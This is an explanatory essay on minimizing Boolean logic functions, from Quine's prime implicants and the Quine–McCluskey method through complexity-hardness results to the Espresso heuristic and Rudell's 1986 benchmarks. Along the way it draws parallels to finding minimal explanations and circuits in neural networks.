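# Hardware logic minimization and the search for minimal explanations of neural networks

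## What it means to minimize a logic function

Logic minimization means finding the smallest logical expression that computes a given function. Circuit designers took it up because a smaller expression usually makes a smaller circuit. A closely related problem in machine learning is finding the smallest set of inputs, or of internal parts, that accounts for what a neural network does. Most of the vocabulary comes from hardware design, and a function with three inputs can illustrate nearly all of it.

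### Terms and covers

A Boolean function takes inputs that are each 0 (false) or 1 (true) and returns a single 0 or 1. A truth table defines the function completely by listing its output for every combination of inputs, but the table doubles in length with each added input. Three inputs need 8 rows, eleven need 2,048, and fifty need more than a quadrillion. A formula for the same function is usually much shorter.

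The formulas that matter here are ORs of product terms, where a product term is an AND of input variables or their negations. Writing a' for "not a", the term a'b is true when a is 0 and b is 1, whatever the other inputs are. Each variable or negated variable in a term is called a literal. The whole formula is true when at least one of its terms is. Every Boolean function that is ever true can be written this way, because one can always write a term containing every variable for each true row of the truth table. Shorter terms allow a smaller formula, since each literal removed doubles the number of input combinations on which the term is true.

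An implicant of a function is a product term that is never true where the function is false. A prime implicant is an implicant that stops being one if any literal is removed. A cover is a set of implicants such that at least one is true wherever the function must be true. Quine (1952) proved in *The Problem of Simplifying Truth Functions* that a simplest formula written as an OR of product terms contains only prime implicants. If a term were not prime, one of its literals could be removed without changing what the formula computes, which would give a simpler formula.

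Quine left open whether "simplest" should mean the fewest terms or the fewest symbols overall. For designers who used a programmable logic array (PLA), the number of terms mattered more because of how the circuit is laid out. A PLA is a block of circuitry with an AND plane and an OR plane. Each row of the AND plane computes one product term. Wires carrying the inputs and their negations cross the rows, and a transistor at a crossing puts that literal into the row's term. The OR plane combines the rows into outputs. Each additional product term adds a row across the whole block. As Rudell explained in *Multiple-Valued Logic Minimization for PLA Synthesis* (1986), the area of a PLA is therefore proportional to the number of terms, and the delay is roughly proportional to it as well. A surplus literal adds only a transistor to an existing row, and Rudell treated the transistor count as a secondary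 concern.

Intel's 1993 Pentium processor illustrates the saving. Its division unit looked up quotient digits in a table of 2,048 entries, addressed by eleven bits. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), a study of the chip under a microscope, found that the whole table fit in 112 PLA rows. One of those rows, with five literals, filled 64 entries, each of which would have needed its own row in an ordinary read-only memory. PLAs were already in decline by then. According to *Modern VLSI Design* (1998), they were less common in CMOS chips than they had been in the older nMOS technology.

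### True unless all three are equal

Take the function of a, b and c that is true unless all three are equal. It is false on 000 and 111 and true on the other six inputs. No single literal is an implicant, because a is true on 111 and a' is true on 000, and the same goes for b and c. A pair of literals works if one is plain and the other negated. There are six such pairs, and they are the prime implicants:

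| Prime implicant | True on these inputs (abc) |
|---|---|
| a'c | 001, 011 |
| a'b | 011, 010 |
| bc' | 010, 110 |
| ac' | 110, 100 |
| ab' | 100, 101 |
| b'c | 101, 001 |

Each prime implicant shares one input with the next in the table, and the last shares 001 with the first. So the six inputs form a ring, with the prime implicants as the links between neighbors. A cover is a set of links that together touch every input.

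One way to express the function is to require that a differs from b or b differs from c, which gives the cover {a'b, ab', b'c, bc'}. This cover is irredundant, meaning that no term can be removed, because each term is the only one that covers some input: a'b for 011, ab' for 100, b'c for 001, and bc' for 110. But {a'b, b'c, ac'} and {ab', bc', a'c} each compute the same function with three terms. Two terms are not enough, since each covers two inputs and there are six to cover. A minimum cover, which is a cover with the fewest terms possible, therefore has three terms for this function, and these two minimum covers share no term.

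The two expressions describe the function in different ways. Unless a, b and c are all equal, the value must rise from 0 to 1 at some step on the way from a to b to c and back to a, and fall from 1 to 0 at another. The terms a'b, b'c and ac' each equal 1 when there is a rise at a particular step, and ab', bc' and a'c each equal 1 when there is a fall.

The example is Quine's, with different letters. He used it to show that striking out superfluous terms and literals until none remain need not produce the simplest formula, though he thought it reasonable on its face to hope that it would. The three-term formulas are "simpler than the original by any conceivable standard of simplicity", but striking out terms and literals cannot turn the four-term formula into either of them.

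Pruning in random order misses the minimum cover of this function one time in three, even though the function has only three inputs. The process starts with all six prime implicants and deletes terms one at a time, skipping any whose removal would leave an input uncovered. The first deletion is always safe. It makes the two neighboring terms indispensable, which leaves three candidates for the second deletion. If the second deletion removes the term directly opposite the first, nothing more can be deleted and four terms remain. Either of the other two choices leads to a cover of three terms. Georgia Tech's lecture notes *Two Level Logic Minimization* describe an irredundant cover as a local optimum and a minimum cover as the global optimum.

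The minimum also depends on whether we write down the function or its negation, and in what form. The opposite function, true when all three inputs are equal, needs only two terms, abc and a'b'c'. A PLA that computes this function and then inverts the output needs two rows, while the direct version needs three. Rudell listed the choice between a function and its negation among the optimizations available to a PLA designer. Quine conceded that a formula in another form might give a cheaper circuit than any OR of product terms.

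### Inputs that never occur

A circuit may never receive certain inputs, or its output for them may not matter. The designer can then leave those outputs unspecified, and the inputs form the function's don't-care set. UNC Charlotte's *Digital Design* gives the example of a sliding switch that sends its position, 1 to 5, as a three-bit number, so the numbers 0, 6 and 7 never arrive. Suppose the circuit should output 1 at positions 2, 3 and 4, and a, b and c are the three bits from left to right. If the output must be 0 for the unused numbers, the simplest formula is "a'b or ab'c'". If the output for those numbers can be either 0 or 1, the formula can be reduced to "b or c'".

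With don't-cares, an implicant may now also be true on don't-care inputs, so prime implicants can expand to include them. A cover must still include every input where the output must be 1, but it doesn't have to include the don't-cares.

If 111 never occurs in the three-input example, the term "a" becomes an implicant, because only 111 ruled it out. The same is true of "b" and "c", so the formula "a or b or c" suffices. It still needs three terms, because any term that is true on two of 001, 010 and 100 is also true on 000, where the function is false. But it has three literals where the earlier minimum had six, so a PLA would use fewer transistors but the same number of rows.

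Now suppose that 000 never occurs either. Every remaining input has the output 1, so the minimum formula is "always true". This formula is correct on all six inputs that occur, but it no longer compares a, b and c, and as a description of the original function it is wrong on 000 and 111.

An engineer who relies on unused inputs must also identify them correctly. The Pentium's division table had large regions that the division algorithm could not reach, and Intel filled them with 0. *Intel's $475 million error* attributes the chip's division bug to a mathematical mistake about the boundary of these regions, which left sixteen cells on the wrong side. The algorithm could reach five of them, and those should have held a 2. Intel blamed a script that had dropped entries, but according to the study, the missing cells follow the mistaken boundary too closely for that explanation. Only about one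 random division in nine billion went wrong, but replacing the chips cost Intel $475 million.

Intel's repair shrank the PLA from 112 rows to 74. The engineers put a 2 in every unused cell, which removed the irregular border between the regions. This in effect treated the unreachable cells as don't-cares, whereas the first design had unnecessarily used rows to keep them at 0.

### Reading a small formula as an explanation

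A truth table lists every output but does not show why the function produces it. A minimal formula omits what makes no difference, so it can be read as a statement of what the output depends on. There is some evidence that people find short formulas easier to understand. Feldman reported in *Nature* in 2000 that the difficulty of learning a concept is directly proportional to the length of the shortest formula equivalent to it. A prime implicant can also explain a single output. The example function is true on 110, and "b is 1 and c is 0" is a complete reason, because the value of a then does not matter. "a is 1 and c is 0" is an equally good reason.

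For a neural network or any other trained classifier, the counterpart of such a reason is a small set of input features, usually called a sufficient reason, that fixes the decision whatever the other features are. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) gives the example of Susan, a patient who is over 55, has blood type A and is overweight. A decision tree returns "yes" for her. Her age and blood type guarantee that answer, and so do her age and weight. A second counterpart is a neural circuit, a subset of the network's parts and the connections between them that researchers propose as responsible for one behavior. In GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, these parts include 144 attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and twelve MLP layers, which process each position separately. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many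 Circuits, One Mechanism*, looked for the neural circuits behind simple copying, in which a model that has read A B C D and later reads A B C again should continue with D.

Researchers use patching to test whether a proposed neural circuit can produce a behavior without the rest of the network. They first run the model on a corrupted prompt, which lacks the cue for the behavior, and record the activations, the numbers that each part passes on. Then they run the model on the intact prompt while overwriting the activations outside the neural circuit with the recorded ones. Some researchers overwrite with zeros or averages instead, and Makou and colleagues warn that the choice of replacement values can change which neural circuit the search finds.

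If the output barely changes, the neural circuit is faithful, meaning that it reproduces the model's behavior without help from the other parts. *MechRL* (2026) scores this by comparing the probabilities that the full model and the patched one assign to the next word. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how language models balance parentheses, accepts a neural circuit as faithful if its score averages 0.9 over the test prompts. This standard is looser than the one for a cover of a logic function, which must give the correct output on every input that matters.

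Researchers prefer small neural circuits because they generally consider them easier to interpret, a convention that Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) trace through the literature in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. The paper distinguishes between a circuit that fails if any single part is removed and one with the fewest possible parts, much as hardware designers distinguish between irredundant and minimum covers. The match is not exact. In a toy network of six parts, Hadad and colleagues identify a three-part circuit that fails if any single part is removed, although one of the three does the whole job alone. The other two carry the same signal and cancel each other, so removing either one breaks the result and removing both restores it. In a cover, an input that has lost its last term stays uncovered however many more terms one removes.

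## Exact methods from 1952 and the proofs that they cannot scale

Quine's 1952 paper also gave a way to find a simplest formula by hand, which is to work out all the prime implicants, tabulate which inputs each one covers, and use the table to choose which to keep. A year later Maurice Karnaugh, an engineer at Bell Labs, published a graphical alternative. A Karnaugh map is a truth table drawn as a grid, with rows and columns ordered so that neighboring cells differ in one input. Each product term is a rectangle of one, two, four or more cells, and the designer looks for the fewest rectangles that cover all the 1s. Most people can do this by eye for four inputs, and with some effort for five or six.

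In 1955 Quine showed how to get the prime implicants from a formula without writing out its truth table. If two terms conflict in exactly one variable, so that one contains b and the other b', the remaining literals of both terms form another implicant. For example, the not-all-equal function has the four-term formula {a'b, ab', b'c, bc'}. The terms a'b and b'c yield a'c, and ab' and bc' yield ac', which are the two prime implicants missing from the formula.

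In 1956, Edward McCluskey turned Quine's approach into a routine that uses binary digits in place of letters. The routine, now called the Quine–McCluskey method, always finds a minimum cover given enough time and memory.

### The Quine–McCluskey method

Seoul National University's *Two-Level Logic Optimization*, a set of lecture slides, works through a function of four inputs that is true on nine of the sixteen combinations. The method starts by sorting those nine by how many 1s they contain, because two combinations that differ in one digit must sit in neighboring groups. Each such pair merges into a pattern with a dash: 0010 and 0011 become 001-, which stands for the term a'b'c. Patterns with dashes in the same places merge again if they differ in one digit. Any pattern that never merges is a prime implicant. Here the nine combinations give ten patterns with one dash. Eight of those merge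 further, into two patterns with two dashes, and the other two do not. The function therefore has four prime implicants, and the covering table marks the inputs that each one covers:

| | 0000 | 0010 | 0011 | 0110 | 0111 | 1000 | 1001 | 1010 | 1101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b'd' | ✓ | ✓ | | | | ✓ | | ✓ | |
| a'c | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | | |
| ab'c' | | | | | | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| ac'd | | | | | | | ✓ | | ✓ |

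If a column has only one mark, every cover made of prime implicants must include the term with that mark, which is called an essential prime implicant. Here, only b'd' covers 0000, only a'c covers 0011, and only ac'd covers 1101, so all three are essential. Together they cover every column, so "b'd' or a'c or ac'd" is the minimum. If the function has don't-cares, the designer includes them in the merging but gives them no columns in the table.

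The not-all-equal function is harder to minimize. Its six true inputs form two groups, {001, 010, 100} and {011, 101, 110}, and six of the nine possible pairs between the groups merge. The resulting patterns cannot merge further. For example, 0-1 and 1-0 have their dashes in the same place but differ in two digits. In the covering table, each of the six inputs has two marks, so no prime implicant is essential.

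The designer next tries dominance, which removes unnecessary rows and columns. If one prime implicant covers everything that another covers, without using more literals, the designer can discard the other. If every prime implicant that covers input x also covers input y, the designer can ignore y, since any choice that covers x also covers y. Neither rule applies to the ring, where any two prime implicants share at most one input and any two inputs share at most one prime implicant. Engineers call a table in this state cyclic.

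Now the method has to branch. Only a'c and b'c cover 001, so the cover must include one of them. If we take a'c, it also covers 011. Of the inputs still uncovered, a'b covers only 010, while bc' covers both 010 and 110, so a'b drops out. In the same way, b'c drops out in favor of ab'. Now only bc' covers 010 and only ab' covers 101, so both are essential, and together with a'c they complete a cover of three terms. The other branch, starting from b'c, leads to the other three-term cover, but the search can skip it because no cover of this function has fewer than three terms, which makes the first answer optimal. Using a lower bound to cut off branches is called branch and bound.

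Unlike random pruning, branching cannot get stuck at four terms, because it tries both ways of covering 001 unless the second provably cannot improve on the first. However, a large cyclic table can require many levels of nested branches, and each level may double the number of cases.

Another approach, Petrick's method, is to write the whole table as a logical formula and multiply it out. The Seoul slides do this for a cyclic table with six prime implicants and six inputs, which is the same ring under other names. The result lists every irredundant cover, two with three terms and three with four. A complete list is convenient for six inputs, but its length can grow exponentially.

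### How many prime implicants there can be

There are 3^n possible product terms in n variables, since each variable can appear plain, negated or not at all. De Colnet and Marquis (2023), in *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits*, credit Dunham and Fridshal (1959) with observing that a function can have more prime implicants than true inputs. They credit Chandra and Markowsky (1978) with families of functions that have on the order of 3^n/n prime implicants, roughly a factor of n fewer than the number of possible terms.

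The not-all-equal function, which is true when one or two of its three inputs are 1, is the smallest member of one such family. For any n divisible by three, the family's function of n inputs is true when the number of 1s is between n/3 and 2n/3, inclusive. Its prime implicants are the terms with n/3 plain literals and n/3 negated ones. The plain literals guarantee enough 1s, the negated ones guarantee enough 0s, and dropping any literal breaks one of these guarantees. The function therefore has n!/((n/3)!)³ prime implicants, one for each way to choose the literals.

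| Inputs | True combinations | Prime implicants |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 50 | 90 |
| 9 | 420 | 1,680 |
| 12 | 3,498 | 34,650 |
| 15 | 28,886 | 756,756 |

At thirty inputs there are about 5.6 trillion prime implicants, while the whole truth table has about a billion rows.

A decision diagram, a branching graph in which many terms share the same nodes, can store very large sets of prime implicants without listing them. *Implicit Computation of Filtered Prime Implicants* (Liem and Dubslaff, 2026) builds on a technique by Coudert and Madre that stores the set this way. But a minimizer must still choose which of them to use. The heuristic programs that followed the exact methods, most notably Espresso, avoided listing the prime implicants by enlarging the terms of a cover they already had.

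A short list of prime implicants does not guarantee a short answer either. The parity function is true when an odd number of its inputs are 1. No two combinations of inputs that make it true differ in just one digit, so none can be merged. Each is therefore an essential prime implicant, and the covering step is trivial. With thirty inputs, the minimum cover has 536,870,912 terms. A chain of 29 exclusive-or gates computes the same function, which is one reason designers later moved beyond ORs of product terms.

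### Hardness depends on how the function arrives

Complexity theory studies whether a cleverer method could avoid this much computation. A problem is in the class NP if a program can check a proposed answer quickly, meaning in time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. An NP-complete problem is one of the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for all the others. An NP-hard problem is at least that hard, whether or not it is in NP itself. Nobody has proved that fast algorithms for NP-complete problems don't exist. This is the P versus NP question, which was still open on December 3, 2026, according to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of the theorists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch. The hardness results below are therefore all conditional, because every one of these problems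 would have a fast algorithm if P equaled NP.

Suppose the designer supplies the full truth table, of length N = 2^n, and asks for a cover with at most k terms. With an input this long, listing the prime implicants takes only polynomial time, because there are at most 3^n of them, or about N^1.6. Checking a proposed cover row by row is also easy. But William Masek proved in 1979 that deciding whether such a cover exists is NP-complete. Richard Karp had shown in 1972 that covering problems are NP-complete in general, which left open whether the tables that come from Boolean functions were an easy special case. Allender and colleagues gave a much simpler proof of Masek's result in 2008.

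Getting close to the minimum is also hard. A greedy algorithm repeatedly picks the prime implicant that covers the most uncovered input combinations. Its cover is at most about 0.7n + 1 times the minimum size, where n is the number of input variables, so for ten variables it is less than eight times the minimum. Vitaly Feldman proved that getting within a factor of n^γ is NP-hard for some constant γ above zero. Khot and Saket showed in 2008 that, under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm achieves a factor of n^(1−ε) for any ε above zero, so the greedy guarantee is close to the best possible.

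Designers with fifty inputs start from a formula of perhaps a few dozen terms, not a truth table, and want the shortest equivalent formula. Even checking an answer is difficult, because a program must confirm that the two formulas agree on every input, and no known method does that quickly in every case. Christopher Umans proved in 1998 that finding the shortest equivalent formula, a problem called minimum equivalent DNF, is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. (DNF, or disjunctive normal form, is an OR of product terms.) NP is the first level of that hierarchy. At the second level, the search for an answer contains another hard search, so a machine that could answer any NP question instantly would still face an NP-style search. Umans showed the following year that approximating the minimum to within a certain fixed power of the input's length is just as hard.

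Even problems about a single term are hard. Liem and Dubslaff note that deciding whether a function has an implicant shorter than a given prime one is also complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. De Colnet and Marquis explain that finding just one prime implicant of an arbitrary formula is NP-hard. A formula that is never true has no prime implicant, and one that is always true has only the empty term, so a program that found prime implicants would also determine whether a formula is never true or always true.

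In 2008, Buchfuhrer and Umans extended the result to formulas that nest ANDs and ORs to any depth. They proved that minimizing these formulas is also complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy under Turing reductions, which may call a hypothetical minimizer many times and combine its answers. Garey and Johnson had listed the problem as open in their 1979 textbook on NP-completeness.

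### The smallest circuit

A circuit can use the output of one gate in several places, while a formula has to repeat the subformula each time. The Minimum Circuit Size Problem (MCSP) is to decide whether a function given by its truth table has a circuit with at most s gates. It is in NP, since a proposed circuit can be checked against the table in polynomial time. Whether it is NP-complete has been an open question for more than fifty years.

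*SAT Reduces to the Minimum Circuit Size Problem with a Random Oracle* (Ilango, 2023) traces the minimum circuit size problem (MCSP) to the Soviet Union of the 1950s, where researchers conjectured that it required perebor, roughly "exhaustive search". Leonid Levin, one of the discoverers of NP-completeness, delayed publishing his NP-completeness results because he hoped to add MCSP to them. No one has yet ruled out that deciding whether a small circuit exists takes linear time while finding the circuit takes brute force.

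Most theorists nevertheless believe that MCSP is intractable, because a fast algorithm for it would rule out one-way functions, on which much of modern cryptography depends. Kabanets and Cai showed this in 2000. Almost every Boolean function needs an enormous circuit, but cryptographers build functions that have small circuits and still look random to any fast program. A fast algorithm for MCSP would distinguish these functions from truly random ones.

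Nobody has yet proved that MCSP is NP-complete. Murray and Williams showed that a proof by the standard kind of reduction, a fast translation of one problem into the other, would also establish that EXP ≠ ZPP, meaning that some problems solvable in exponential time have no fast randomized algorithm that never errs. Nearly everyone believes this, but nobody knows how to prove it. Ilango avoided this obstacle by proving that MCSP is NP-hard when the circuits and the translation have access to a shared random function. Ilango considers this result the strongest evidence so far that MCSP is NP-complete in the ordinary setting.

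Mazor and Pass (2026) show in *Gap MCSP is not (Levin) NP-complete in Obfustopia* that, under strong cryptographic assumptions, certain approximate versions of MCSP are not NP-hard under reductions that also translate solutions. These versions could still be NP-hard under other kinds of reduction.

For circuits with several outputs, Ilango, Loff and Oliveira proved NP-hardness in 2020. The version with unspecified entries, the circuit designer's don't-cares, is also NP-hard, but the form of the input matters again. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, define it with a list of input–output pairs, so unspecified inputs take up no space. The other form gives the whole truth table with some entries left blank. Because that input is much longer, an algorithm can run longer before it counts as slow, which makes hardness more difficult to prove.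 Ilango showed in 2020 that the blank-entry version is hard under translations that take subexponential time. Shuichi Hirahara proved it NP-hard in 2022 under randomized translations that run in polynomial time. Cavalar, de Rezende and colleagues (2026), in *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size*, point out that Hirahara's proof also covers approximation, but only within a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed power of n.

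The difference between those two kinds of translation began to matter in October 2026, when OpenAI proved that the exponential-time hypothesis is false. The hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about satisfying logical formulas, takes time at least 2^(cn) on n variables for some constant c > 0. Several results on circuit and formula size assume it, including the main theorems that Cavalar and colleagues had published in July, but Hirahara's theorem does not. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that the consequences of the hypothesis may still be true, but they now need other support.

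MCSP itself appears to be still open in early December 2026, despite recent AI-generated proofs of other open problems. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) describes OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts on October 6, which solved 372 major open problems but made no progress on P versus NP. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index on Fortnow's website, sorts the theoretical computer science results into forty families, none of which concerns MCSP.

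### What the theorems mean for a working designer

Engineers gave up on exact minimization before most of these theorems existed, because a table with millions of rows would not fit in the memory of a 1970s computer. IBM researchers published MINI, a heuristic minimizer that does not guarantee a minimum cover, in September 1974, five years before Masek's proof and twenty-four years before Umans's.

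Worst-case hardness concerns the slowest inputs as their size grows without limit. If P ≠ NP, any exact minimizer will be slow on some functions, but those may not be functions anyone wants to build. The four-input example above needed no branching. Fortnow's *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025) observes that current tools can solve or closely approximate many practical instances of NP-complete problems, and it treats a proof of NP-completeness as a reason to try other approaches. The same caution applies to later hardness results about finding small neural circuits.

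A theoretical speed-up can also make little difference in practice. OpenAI's algorithm for 3-SAT replaces the n in the exponent of the running time with roughly n·log log n/√(log n). For a formula with a million variables, this is about 0.97n, using base-2 logarithms and ignoring the hidden constant.

A heuristic that has done well on practical cases may still miss the minimum on a new function. If it returns a cover with 112 terms, one with 90 could still exist. To know how much smaller a cover could be, the designer needs the exact minimum or a lower bound for that function.

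## Espresso and how close its answers came to the optimum, 1974 to 1986

Researchers at IBM and the University of California, Berkeley began developing Espresso, a heuristic minimizer, in 1981. In 1986, Rudell tested it on 104 functions that an exact program could also solve, most of them from real chips, and found that its covers had about 1% more terms than the minimum. On some random functions its covers were more than 10% too large, which Rudell discovered only by trying a more thorough search.

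### From MINI to Espresso-MV

MINI, which Se June Hong, R. G. Cain and Daniel Ostapko developed at IBM, starts from the cover the designer supplies and repeatedly rewrites its terms. De Micheli's Stanford lecture slides, *Heuristic Two-Level Logic Optimization*, describe three operations that programs of this kind apply. Expansion enlarges terms and drops any that a larger term now contains. Reduction shrinks terms as far as the cover allows. Reshaping enlarges one term in a pair while shrinking the other. Ostapko and Hong's *Generating Test Examples for Heuristic Boolean Minimization* (1974), published in the same journal issue as the MINI paper, addressed how to test such a program.

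A later program, PRESTO, differs from MINI in how it checks that an enlarged term is still an implicant. MINI computes a cover of the inputs where the function is false and checks that the enlarged term contains none of them. PRESTO checks that every input in the term is either one where the function is true or a don't-care. It therefore does not need to compute the function's complement, but each check is a harder logical problem.

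Espresso grew out of logic-synthesis work that began in 1979 at IBM's Watson Research Center and at Berkeley. According to Brayton, Hachtel and colleagues (1984), in *Logic Minimization Algorithms for VLSI Synthesis*, Richard Newton drew their attention to new minimization heuristics in 1980, and they held a seminar at IBM in the summer of 1981 to compare existing methods. A first program, ESPRESSO-I, did well enough that they combined their results into Espresso-II, which was running in the programming language APL by the summer of 1982. The name refers to express delivery and black coffee.

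Rudell began graduate school at Berkeley in the fall of 1983 and rewrote Espresso-II in C as a master's project, which he finished in January 1984. His adviser, Alberto Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, then encouraged him to extend the algorithms to variables with more than two values, and the extended program was called Espresso-MV.

Espresso-MV was also the better program for ordinary PLAs. A PLA usually has several outputs, and one term can serve more than one of them. Espresso-MV treats a PLA with m outputs as a function with one output and one extra input, whose m values stand for the original outputs. On the 56 test cases in the Espresso book, it returned 5,993 terms, compared with 6,001 for the earlier C program, and took 560 seconds instead of 992. It also minimized the control logic of a machine with 93 states, which its predecessor had failed to do. That function has more than 100 inputs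 and more than 5,000 don't-care terms when written with two-valued variables, and a two-valued minimizer had not finished after an hour on an IBM 3081 mainframe. Espresso-MV took about 18 minutes. *Multiple-Valued Minimization for PLA Optimization* (Rudell and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 1987) presents both this heuristic and an exact version of it.

### Expand, prune, reduce

Like MINI, Espresso checks its expansions against a cover of the inputs where the output must be 0. It repeats three steps, called EXPAND, IRREDUNDANT and REDUCE.

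EXPAND replaces each term with a prime implicant that contains it, and there are often several to choose from. A simple program tries to drop literals from left to right and keeps every legal deletion. Rudell had seen this approach produce covers several times larger than the optimum. Espresso first looks for another term in the cover that the term could expand to contain, and if it finds one, it expands the term that way. This guarantees that the cover gets shorter whenever a single expansion can shorten it. Once the term can't expand to contain any more terms, Espresso drops the literal that gives the most overlap with terms the expanding term can still partly cover. When there are no such terms, it looks for the largest prime implicant still available.

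IRREDUNDANT removes terms that the others make superfluous. Deleting them one at a time can leave too many, as random pruning did with the not-all-equal function. Inverting one input of an example from De Micheli gives this same function, with a cover containing five of its six prime implicants: bc', a'b, a'c, b'c and ab'. Only bc' covers 110 and only ab' covers 100, so both must stay. They leave 011 and 001 uncovered. A program that tests a'c first will delete it, because a'b covers 011 and b'c covers 001. It must then keep both of those terms, and ends with four. IRREDUNDANT instead builds a covering table for the three doubtful terms and looks for the fewest that cover the remaining inputs, which here is a'c alone. In practice the table stays small, because the program first identifies the terms that are obviously needed and those that obviously aren't.

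After the first round of EXPAND and IRREDUNDANT, Espresso sets the essential prime implicants aside and treats the inputs they cover as don't-cares until the search is over.

The remaining terms form an irredundant cover of prime implicants, which is a local optimum. To escape it, REDUCE replaces each term with the smallest one that still includes the inputs no other term covers. This adds literals to the cover but gives its terms room to expand in other directions. Espresso repeats REDUCE, EXPAND and IRREDUNDANT until the number of terms stops falling.

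The result of REDUCE depends on the order in which it processes the terms. When two terms overlap, the one processed first shrinks, and the other must then keep the inputs they shared. Espresso-MV alternates between two orderings so that the same terms do not always shrink first. Rudell also tried random orderings, but they hardly changed the final covers.

### The loop on the not-all-equal function

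The four-term cover {a'b, ab', b'c, bc'} is a good test because deleting terms cannot improve it. Suppose REDUCE takes the terms in that order. The term a'b covers 010 and 011, but bc' also covers 010, so a'b shrinks to the single input 011. The term ab' covers 100 and 101, but b'c also covers 101, so ab' shrinks to 100. The other two terms cannot shrink, since each is now the only term covering its two inputs.

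EXPAND then enlarges 011 and 100 again. Neither can swallow another term, and each has two prime implicants of equal size to choose from. Everything depends on the pair of choices:

| 011 expands to | 100 expands to | What IRREDUNDANT finds | Terms left |
|---|---|---|---|
| a'c | ab' | b'c is redundant | 3 |
| a'b | ac' | bc' is redundant | 3 |
| a'b | ab' | nothing (this is the original cover) | 4 |
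| a'c | ac' | nothing (a different irredundant cover) | 4 |

In the first row, a'c now covers 001 and ab' covers 101 again. These are the only inputs that b'c covers, so b'c can be removed, leaving {a'c, ab', bc'}, one of the two minimum covers. In the last row, the program has moved to a new local optimum that is no better than the old one.

For such cases, Espresso has a further step called LAST_GASP. It shrinks each term as far as possible as though the others were still at full size, so the order no longer matters. The original cover shrinks to 011, 100, 001 and 110. These four terms leave 010 and 101 uncovered, but Espresso uses them only to find new prime implicants. It tries to expand each shrunken term to cover another. The term a'c covers both 011 and 001, and ac' covers both 110 and 100. Espresso adds these two to the original four, giving all six prime implicants, and runs IRREDUNDANT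 on the result. Once the program has chosen any one of the six, dominance determines the rest and three terms remain. The other four-term cover in the table leads to the same result.

LAST_GASP takes little computation because few shrunken terms can expand to cover another. Rudell added an optional version that takes more, SUPER_GASP, which he called the program's strong mode. For each shrunken term, it collects every prime implicant that contains the term, whether or not that implicant covers another shrunken term, and IRREDUNDANT then chooses among them. If there are too many to collect, the program uses LAST_GASP instead.

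### Proving that no smaller cover exists

A three-term cover of the not-all-equal function must be a minimum, because no prime implicant covers more than one of the inputs 001, 010 and 100. The terms a'c and b'c cover 001, a'b and bc' cover 010, and ab' and ac' cover 100, so any cover needs at least three terms.

The same argument gives a lower bound for any function. Rudell's program looks for a set of rows in the covering table (one row per input, or per group of inputs with the same prime implicants) in which no two rows share a prime implicant. The size of any such set is a lower bound on the number of terms. Finding the largest one is NP-hard, so the program builds a set greedily. It starts with the row that shares prime implicants with the fewest other rows, then keeps adding rows that share none with those already chosen.

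The bound can be lower than the true minimum. Rudell's example is a table with three rows and three terms, in which every pair of rows shares one term. No two rows are independent, so the bound is 1, but no single term covers all three rows, and the true minimum is 2.

Espresso-MV's exact mode lists all the prime implicants and then uses this bound in a branch-and-bound search. It adds the number of terms chosen so far to the bound for what remains uncovered, and abandons the branch if the sum is at least the size of the best cover already found. The search ends as soon as a cover matches the bound for the whole table. Cordone, Ferrandi and colleagues later worked on this covering problem in *An Efficient Heuristic Approach to Solve the Unate Covering Problem*. They combined decision diagrams with Lagrangian relaxation, which replaces the requirement to cover each row with a penalty for leaving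 it uncovered.

### The 1986 test

Rudell assembled 134 PLAs, of which 111 came from industrial or university chip designs and 23 computed mathematical functions such as multiplication and square roots. He ran two exact programs on each of them, Espresso-MV in its exact mode and McBoole, which Michel Dagenais and colleagues had written at McGill University. Each program had five hours per PLA on an Apollo DN660 workstation with four megabytes of memory. Rudell then graded the PLAs by how hard they had proved to be:

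| Grade | PLAs | Solved by Espresso-MV (exact) | Solved by McBoole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial: the essential prime implicants are a minimum cover | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Noncyclic: the covering table has no cyclic part | 56 | 54 | 56 |
| Cyclic, solved by at least one program | 42 | 41 | 21 |
| Cyclic, unsolved | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Too many prime implicants to list | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 134 | 104 | 86 |

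Together, McBoole and Espresso-MV solved 107 of the 134 PLAs. McBoole was better at listing prime implicants, and Espresso-MV was better at cyclic tables, where its lower bound helped. McBoole ran for 58 hours without finishing on a PLA called sqr6, which Espresso-MV solved in about 100 seconds. Espresso-MV also found the 121-term minimum for a four-bit multiplier in a little over an hour. As far as Rudell knew, no earlier program had solved either one.

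These results gave Rudell a yardstick for the heuristic. On the 104 PLAs that Espresso-MV's exact mode had solved, the numbers of terms were as follows:

| Grade | PLAs | Heuristic | Strong mode | Exact minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 9 | 243 | 243 | 243 |
| Noncyclic | 54 | 3,371 | 3,361 | 3,360 |
| Cyclic | 41 | 3,463 | 3,427 | 3,395 |
| Total | 104 | 7,077 | 7,031 | 6,998 |
| Total time (seconds) | | 3,920 | 6,332 | 67,974 |

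The heuristic used 79 more terms than necessary, or 1.1%, and ran about seventeen times faster than the exact mode. Strong mode removed 46 of those 79 terms but took about 60% longer. The heuristic's covers had slightly fewer literals than the exact ones, 71,906 against 72,451, because the exact mode minimized only the number of terms and used a heuristic cleanup to reduce the literals.

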